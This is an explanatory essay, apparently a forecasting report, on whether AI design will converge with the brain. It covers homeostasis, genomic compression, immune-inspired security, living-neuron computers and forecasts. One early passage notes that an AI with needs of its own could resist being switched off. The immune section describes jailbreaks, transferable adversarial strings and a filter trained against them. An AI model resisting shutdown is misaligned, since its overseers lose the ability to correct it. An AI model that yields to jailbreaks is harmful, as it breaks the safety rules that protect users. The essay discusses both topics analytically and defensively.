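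Homeostasis might also help agents care about one another. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gave simulated agents vulnerable bodies and rewarded them for keeping their own internal state healthy. Some agents could observe a partner's state, while others had their own state directly linked to it. Agents helped their partners only when the partner's distress also changed their own state, not when they merely observed it. The simulated worlds were very simple, but the result is consistent with Byrnes's view that understanding what others want doesn't make a system care about it.

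Giving an AI needs of its own has a serious drawback. An AI with a set point for its own battery charge or physical condition has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Developers can avoid this by tying set points to the task, such as the temperature of a building, rather than to the machine's survival. But that leaves out the self-maintenance that Ororbia and Friston consider essential.

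### Growth from a compact code

A human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 86 billion, so a list giving only the target of each connection would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome can hold only about 6 × 10⁹ bits (750 megabytes), roughly 600,000 times too few to list every connection in the brain. But the genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, far more than the 63,000 or so needed to list the roughly 7,000 connections among its 302 neurons.

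The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell should connect to which. Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In 2019 he argued that it may be an advantage, because only general rules can pass through it, and these are more likely to work in new situations.

Zador and colleagues published a test of the idea in 2024. They gave every unit in an ordinary neural network a short binary label. A second, much smaller network, serving as the genome, took the labels of two units as input and calculated the weight of the connection between them. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights. Ten binary digits are enough to label each unit, so the small network needs 20 inputs. With 30 units in its middle layer and one output, it would contain 661 numbers, about 1,500 times fewer than the layer it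 describes.

The team compressed several standard networks by a factor of hundreds or more. Before any training, networks grown from the compressed code could perform nearly as well as the fully trained originals. On more complex tasks, the compression also helped the networks learn new but related tasks. This supports Zador's argument, though the networks were far smaller than today's language models.

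Other researchers have copied growth more literally. In 2020 a team led by Alexander Mordvintsev at Google trained a rule with about 8,000 weights that determined how each cell in a grid changed according to the state of its neighbours. Starting from a single cell, the grid grew into a picture of a lizard, though no cell held a plan of the whole animal. When the team also trained the rule on damaged pictures, the lizard could regrow missing parts.

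Developers would have a reason to grow models from a compact code if it proved useful, especially if it let a model learn from less data. But AI companies don't face the problem that the genome solves. An animal has to pass on its design through a single cell, whereas a company can copy all of a model's weights exactly. If it wants a smaller file, it can store the weights in fewer bits or train a small model to imitate a large one. Zador's method also runs on ordinary computers, so developers could adopt it widely without making their hardware more life-like.

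Like mortal hardware, growth could also force developers to test every copy of a model separately. Chance and surroundings affect how animals develop, and even identical twins have differently wired brains. Developers could remove the randomness from an AI model's growth, but growth would then be little more than a way to compress a file.

### Defences modelled on the immune system

Living things have two defences that could make AI more secure. An immune system learns to recognise intruders, and differences between individuals make it unlikely that one disease will kill them all.

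In 1994 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues turned part of the first defence into an algorithm called negative selection. The body makes immune cells with random receptors and destroys many of those that react to its own tissue, so most of the survivors react only to foreign material. Forrest's program generates random detectors, discards any that match normal activity on a computer, and raises an alarm if any remaining detector matches later activity.

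Suppose a random detector has a 1% chance of matching any given pattern. With 500 detectors, the chance that all of them miss an intruder is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But the program must discard any detector that matches a normal pattern. If there are 100 normal patterns, about 37% of candidates pass, so the program has to generate about 1,400 to get 500. If there are 1,000, only about 0.004% pass, and it has to generate nearly 12 million.

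Normal activity on a large AI service is far more varied than this, so simple negative selection would be impractical. It has also performed poorly against ordinary methods. In 2005 Thomas Stibor and colleagues found that one version needed examples of both normal and abnormal behaviour to be accurate, while a standard statistical method needed only normal examples.

Immune memory has a more promising counterpart in language models. Attackers use prompts called jailbreaks to make a model ignore its safety rules. In 2024 researchers, including staff at Anthropic, took one example of each type of jailbreak, had a language model write many variations on it, and used the variations to train a filter. Their best version cut the success rate of attacks similar to the examples by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15. The defence resembles an immune system,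 which prepares for later infections after one exposure to a germ, but it consists entirely of standard software.

The second defence, diversity, is already common in computing. Forrest and colleagues proposed in 1997 that computers running the same software should differ slightly, as members of a species do. Modern operating systems place parts of a program at random addresses in memory, so an attack that relies on a particular address often fails on another machine.

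Diversity is harder to achieve among AI models, because models with similar designs and training data probably share many of the same faults. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues calculated strings of text that made small open models break their safety rules, and found that many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies. Suppose a company checks every request with ten models, and a given attack has a one in five chance of fooling each of them. If their weaknesses were independent, the chance of fooling all ten would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. Shared weaknesses make that chance higher.

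Truly different designs might therefore improve security, and a brain-inspired model could be one of them. But this argument favours variety, so it would count against every developer adopting brain-inspired designs. Variety also costs money, because the company has to train, test and run several models. An AI immune system could also block harmless requests, much as an autoimmune disease attacks healthy tissue. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.5% of a million harmless requests a day would turn away 5,000.

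### Computers made of living neurons

The strongest convergence claim is that engineers will stop imitating living cells and use them instead. The best-known experiment of this kind so far is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published in 2022. Friston was a co-author.

The team grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball:

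1. Electrodes stimulated one area of the culture. The location and frequency of the pulses indicated where the ball was.
2. The software measured the neurons' firing in other areas and moved the paddle up or down according to which were more active.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular signal. If it missed, they received four seconds of irregular stimulation.

Points are not an obvious reward for neurons in a dish, so the researchers needed another kind. They relied on Friston's theory that living systems act in ways that make their surroundings more predictable. If he is right, the cells should change their activity to avoid the irregular signal.

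Both human and mouse cultures had longer rallies on average in the 15 minutes after the first 5 minutes of a session than in those first 5. The controls included dishes without cells, kidney cells in place of neurons, and neurons that received no information about the ball. Neurons that received the ball's position but no feedback on hits and misses didn't improve in the same way. The controls make it unlikely that the electronics alone produced the effect, but the cultures remained poor players. A program of a few lines can play this game almost perfectly by moving the paddle to the height of the ball.

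Kagan and colleagues described the cultures as showing sentience, by which they meant responding to sensory information through adaptive internal processes. In 2023 neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected in the same journal that the results didn't justify claims of sentience or intelligence. Most readers take "sentient" to mean able to feel, and the experiment didn't test that. The critics were right about the word, but the cultures' play improved whether or not they are called sentient.

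The most interesting claim for living neurons is that they learn from little experience. The Cortical Labs team later compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the cultures improved more when each played the same small number of rallies. That could matter for tasks where practice is hard to get, but it matters little in Pong, because an algorithm can easily play millions of simulated rallies.

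In 2023 researchers at Indiana University and elsewhere described Brainoware, a system that uses a brain organoid, a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells. They turned recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels into electrical pulses and trained an ordinary program to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days. Conventional software does this task more accurately, and some of the learning took place in the program rather than in the organoid.

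Cortical Labs began selling a self-contained biological computer, the CL1, in 2025 for about $35,000. It holds up to about 800,000 human neurons and has pumps, filters and temperature control that can keep them alive for up to six months. Customers can also use the company's machines over the internet. In early 2026 the company showed a culture of about 200,000 neurons playing the shooting game Doom. The culture did better than random play but far worse than a competent person. An independent developer set up the demonstration in about a week, which suggests that the machines have become much easier to program. But he also trained the software that turned the game into electrical signals, so it is hard to know how much the cells contributed. The company has since announced plans for small data centres of CL1 machines in Melbourne and Singapore.

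Energy efficiency is the usual commercial argument for living neurons, but the CL1 doesn't yet provide it. A rack of 30 machines reportedly uses up to about 1,000 watts, or roughly 33 watts each, much of it presumably to keep the cells alive and run the electronics:

| | Neurons | Power | Neurons per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 86 billion | 20 watts | 4.3 billion |
| CL1 | 800,000 | 33 watts | About 24,000 |

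By this measure the brain is about 180,000 times as efficient. Matching its number of neurons would take 107,500 CL1s, which would cost about $3.8 billion and use 3.5 megawatts. The gap should narrow with larger cultures, because more neurons could share the same pumps and electronics. But thick tissue needs something like blood vessels to supply the cells in the middle with oxygen, and engineers would still have to get information into and out of the tissue.

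Living computers are also literally mortal, so they share the drawbacks of mortal hardware, such as the lack of backups. Infection can destroy a culture at any time, and the owner then has to grow and train another.

Computers that contain living human neurons raise ethical problems that silicon chips don't. The neurons are grown from donated cells, sometimes given for general research, and the donors may not have expected a company to train the neurons to play video games. A CL1 has nearly as many neurons as a honeybee but lacks a bee's brain structure, senses and body. There is no good evidence that such a culture feels anything. There would be more reason to worry about this if companies built much larger and more organised tissue to make it more capable, particularly if they trained it with signals that it acted to avoid. Regulators would then have to decide whether to give the tissue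 protections like those for laboratory animals.

No leading AI developer is publicly known to use living neurons in its products. The most natural customers for the CL1 are laboratories that want to see how drugs or diseases affect human neurons as they process information. These laboratories need living cells because they study them, so strong sales to them would be weak evidence about the future of AI design.

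## What observations would confirm or refute the claim?

The convergence claim has no date, so nothing can refute it. If AI still looks nothing like a brain in 2040, a believer can say that convergence will happen by 2060. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that people with confident opinions about AI are often this vague, and asks them to make predictions that could turn out wrong and to give each one a probability.

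### A test for each level

The thresholds and dates below are judgement calls. They are useful only if both sides accept them before the results come in.

| Level | What to measure | Result that supports convergence | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Practice that a robot needs to learn new physical tasks | By the end of 2030, a robot learns ten unfamiliar tasks in a row with at most ten times the practice a person needs, and keeps 90% of its skill at the first | The best robots need over 1,000 times as much practice as a person, or lose their earlier skills |
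| Internal representation | Brain similarity scores of the ten most capable models, using the same recordings each time | By the end of 2030, scores in both language and vision are at least 0.1 higher than those of the ten best models of 2025 | Scores stay level or fall |
| Learning algorithm | The effect of replacing a brain-derived mechanism in a leading model | By the end of 2032, one of the five leading developers uses a mechanism that needs at least 25% less computation than the best ordinary alternative | No brain-derived mechanism in a leading model saves as much as 5% |
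| Hardware | Share of the five largest developers' tokens that come from neuromorphic chips | At least 10% by the end of 2035 | Less than 1% |
| Material | Paid computing by living cells, outside biology and medicine | By the end of 2040, customers choose cells because they beat silicon on cost or accuracy in independent tests | Only people who study cells buy them |

Results between the two thresholds would leave the question open.

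The learning-algorithm test should replace the brain-inspired mechanism with the best ordinary alternative and give both versions the same chance to train. Deleting the mechanism isn't enough, because almost any model gets worse when it loses a part. When researchers made this kind of comparison with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, they found that its hierarchy added little to its scores.

For hardware, the result depends on what counts as neuromorphic. If keeping memory close to computation were enough, many ordinary AI chips would qualify, and the neuromorphic share might pass 10% even if no chip imitated neurons. A stricter definition would also require chips to send signals only when something changes. Measuring the share in tokens is better than measuring it in operations, because a spike and a multiplication don't do the same amount of work.

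Nobody publishes this share, but suppose it was 0.01% in late 2026. To reach 10% by the end of 2035, it would have to grow a thousandfold, doubling about every 11 months while the rest of the industry also grows. At that rate it should pass 0.3% by the middle of 2031, so observers could check then whether the forecast was on course.

The predicted order, with designs drawing on the brain first and wider biology later, also needs testing. AlphaEvolve already borrows from evolution and runs on ordinary chips. If similar methods spread while no leading model learns the way a brain does, engineers will have drawn on wider biology without drawing on the brain first.

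None of these results would show that safety or security was the cause. Showing that would require a developer to choose a more expensive or less capable brain-like design because independent tests had found that it did less harm or was harder to attack.

### How to misread the evidence

Almost any successful design will resemble the brain in some way if people look for a resemblance afterwards. Suppose each new feature has a 30% chance of looking like something in the brain by accident. A design with ten new features then has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of containing at least one that looks brain-like. To avoid counting such accidents as evidence, forecasters could write two lists in advance: features that brains have and today's AI lacks, such as learning rules that use only local signals, and useful features that brains can't have, such as combining what thousands of copies have learned.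 If features from both lists spread equally fast, AI isn't converging on the brain in particular.

Counting publications can also mislead. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) review dozens of alternatives to the transformer's standard attention in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, but when they checked a public leaderboard in October 2025, they knew of no model in the top ten that used one. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* counts 125 named designs between 2012 and 2024 and fits a curve that levels off at about 142, which would mean that researchers have already found 88% of the designs they ever will. But the count gives a design that millions of people use the same weight as one that nobody used again after its first paper, and a smooth curve can't predict a new family of designs.

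Two systems can have similar functions without having similar designs. Fichtl and colleagues describe models with separate short-term, long-term and permanent memories, one of which stores surprising inputs. People also remember surprises, but separate short-term and long-term storage doesn't make a system brain-like, since an office has both in its desks and filing cabinets. To show that a model's memory works like a brain's, researchers would have to disrupt the matching parts of each and see whether the same problems followed.

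The hardest problem is that there is only one natural example of human-level intelligence, since all 8 billion human brains inherited the same basic design. From one example, we can't tell whether spikes are essential to intelligence or just a good way for living cells to send signals over a distance. Crows and octopuses help a little, because much of their intelligence evolved separately from ours, but they also use spikes and neither reaches human level.

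A machine that matched people at everything without spiking neurons would show that intelligence doesn't need them. If a machine with spiking neurons did so first, that wouldn't show they were necessary, because another design might also have worked.

### Which evidence separates the possibilities?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, can show which observations are worth waiting for. Consider three hypotheses:

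- **Convergence through to hardware:** AI comes to resemble the brain in what it does, how it learns and what chips it runs on.
- **Convergence in function only:** AI comes to do what people do, but with its own algorithms and chips.
- **Divergence:** AI becomes less like people even in what it does.

After each observation, the new probability of a hypothesis is

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ total

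The likelihood is the chance of seeing the observation if the hypothesis is true. The total is the sum of old probability × likelihood for all three hypotheses. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration:

| Observation | Through to hardware | Function only | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, leading models keep learning on the job | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| By 2030, another design replaces the transformer | 60% | 40% | 50% |
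| In 2035, neuromorphic chips produce under 1% of tokens | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| In 2035, neuromorphic chips produce over 10% of tokens | 60% | 2% | 1% |

Suppose each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, and leading models do begin to keep learning on the job. The overall probability of that observation is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.6. The probability of convergence through to hardware rises to (0.8 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.6, or 44%. Convergence in function only also rises to 44%, and divergence falls to 11%. The observation counts heavily against divergence, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of convergence because it is equally likely under both.

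The share of tokens produced on neuromorphic hardware does distinguish convergence through to hardware from convergence in function alone. If neuromorphic hardware then produces under 1% of tokens, the probability of convergence through to hardware falls from 44% to 8%, and the probability of convergence in function alone rises to 73%. If it produces over 10%, the probability of convergence through to hardware rises to 96%.

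By contrast, if another architecture replaced the transformer, it would be a major change but weak evidence, because the successor could as easily be unlike the brain as like it. Starting again from one third each, the probabilities would change only to 40%, 27% and 33%.

The results depend on the numbers chosen. If, under the hardware hypothesis, the chance of neuromorphic chips staying under 1% were 30% instead of 10%, the hypothesis's probability would fall to 21% rather than 8%. No likelihood should be zero, because that would reduce the hypothesis's probability to zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

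People tend to be too sure of such numbers. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened.

The three hypotheses also omit a brain-like learning algorithm running on GPUs, which is what Steven Byrnes expects. A fuller calculation would include it as a fourth hypothesis.

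### The transformer wager

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a well-known bet on whether the transformer will be replaced, though its replacement would reveal little about brains. Frankle bet Rush that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most benchmarks in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The bet was still open in early October 2026.

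Forecasters on two websites gave this outcome very different odds. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98% in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, where people bet with play money, stood at 64% in April 2026.

Some of the gap may come from uncertainty about what counts as transformer-like. One Manifold trader asked Rush about models that divide work among several experts, and reported that such models count as long as the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with layers that update a running summary of the text, and got a less definite answer.

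Hybrid models could affect the outcome. By May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues had found several open models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Google's Gemma 4, that mix full attention with forms that need less computation. These models reached the leaderboard's top five for web development and top 20 for general text. But they still rely on attention, so Frankle looks likely to win unless the judges read "transformer-like" very narrowly.

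A win for Rush wouldn't necessarily support the convergence claim. The best-known rivals to attention include state space models, whose mathematics comes from control theory rather than neuroscience. They save computation by keeping only a fixed-size summary of the text, as the model on Loihi 2 did, so they can't recall an unlimited amount of earlier detail. People have the same limit, so switching to these models could make AI more human-like in one respect, but the limit is a weakness that developers want to avoid. They can do so by keeping some attention layers, which may be why hybrids are catching up faster than pure alternatives.

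Fichtl and colleagues expect full attention to remain central in the most capable models for the foreseeable future. They see more room for other designs on small devices, where memory and computing power are limited. New methods for converting trained transformers into other designs are also making it easier to switch.

### Other forecasts

Several other questions define the transformer's success differently. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* requires the transformer to lose its lead in most of four areas (language, vision, mixed media and time series), and hybrids that include it don't count as a loss. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* is about whether the best system will be recognisably a slightly modified version of 2024's language models. Manifold's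 *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts any model that relies mainly on attention to combine information from different parts of the input.

| Outcome | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers lose their dominance before 2028 | 15% | Manifold, April 2026, 6 traders |
| The best AI on 1 January 2027 is a slightly modified transformer | 80% | Manifold, November 2025, 4 traders |
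| The same on 1 January 2030 | 52% | Manifold, November 2025, 4 traders |
| The first AGI is a transformer | 44% | Manifold, February 2026 |

With so few traders, one person can move some of these prices a lot. Still, the general pattern is plausible. Forecasters expect the transformer to last for the next year or two but are unsure about 2030. None of the questions is about whether its successor would resemble a brain.

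In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave whole brain emulation a 1.3% chance of being the first route to human-level AI. To count, an emulated person would have to be sane and lasting, and come before any other AI that matched people at most mental tasks. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. These forecasts count strongly against emulation coming first, but not against designs that borrow more loosely from the brain.

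The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for AAAI (2025), a panel report on the future of AI research. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies.

That percentage may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. Only 36%, or about 170 people, answered the questions for another chapter of AAAI's report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar number answered the question on scaling, about 130 people held the majority view. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

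More basically, researchers can doubt scaling without expecting brain-like AI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists functions that the panel found weak or missing in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory for events. Brains have all three, but the list doesn't specify how engineers should supply them. Researchers have misjudged this before. In Müller and Bostrom's older survey, more respondents chose cognitive science than neural networks.

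Some leaders of AI companies also think major new ideas may be coming. The publication Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs "one or two big ideas". Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as betting that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. Neither said that the ideas would come from the brain.

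### What if AI designs the next AI?

AI systems may find the next architecture themselves. Fichtl and colleagues describe an early step in this direction, a program called STAR. It represents each network design as a combination of standard parts, tests many combinations for quality, speed or memory use, and makes new designs from the best ones. Some of its designs beat carefully tuned transformers and hybrids. One became LFM2, a language model for small devices, after slight changes.

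STAR uses an evolutionary search method, but it doesn't select designs for their resemblance to living things. Automated search could therefore move AI design further from biology, especially if it can test far more designs than people can.

Suppose one new design in 1,000 is a real improvement. A team that tests 50 a year has about a 5% chance of finding one. If hints from neuroscience made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to 39%. An AI that tested 5,000 designs a year would have a 99% chance without any hints. Inspiration from the brain is therefore most valuable when experiments are scarce. They may remain scarce for the largest models, because an AI designer still has to pay for each training run, and a design that works well in a small model can work less well in a large one.

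AI systems that design architectures could also favor familiar designs. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* suggests that researchers who rely on AI may settle on the designs that AI systems are best at judging. The training data of these systems contains far more about transformers than about any rival architecture.

AI could make neuroscience much easier to apply. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes PATHFINDER, a Google tool that traces neurons through images of brain tissue and can check about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre, the amount of mouse cortex that MICrONS mapped, would take about 1.7 years. A human brain is more than a million times as large, but the work can be divided among many machines. The essay predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within a few decades.

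A complete wiring map of the brain wouldn't reveal its learning rule. AI could also help find that rule by proposing candidates, testing them against recordings of brain activity and building the promising ones into models. This would give designers many more brain-derived ideas to try, but those ideas would still have to outperform the alternatives.

This may matter less if language models reach some threshold of general intelligence before a rival design can overtake them, which Transformer considers increasingly likely. Neuroscience would then influence AI mainly through the choices those models made. Forecasters don't expect these models to master the brain quickly. On a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), they gave a 1% chance that anyone would upload a human mind within five years of AGI.

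However, new designs could spread faster than they used to. Astral Codex Ten points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have enormous computing power ready for any new design they trust, so a brain-inspired algorithm could go from almost no use to wide use within a couple of years. A low share in 2030 wouldn't rule out a high one in 2032. Hardware would probably change more slowly, because companies would have to manufacture and install new chips.

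Automated design could also help tell convergence from imitation. A search program that scores designs only on performance won't favour a feature just because brains have it, although people still choose the parts it can combine. Researchers could run many searches with different sets of parts, leaving out anything taken from neuroscience. If the searches kept producing sparse spikes or local learning rules, that would be strong evidence that the demands of intelligence favour them. If they kept producing designs with no counterpart in biology, it would be hard to argue that the brain's way of working is one of only a few that succeed.
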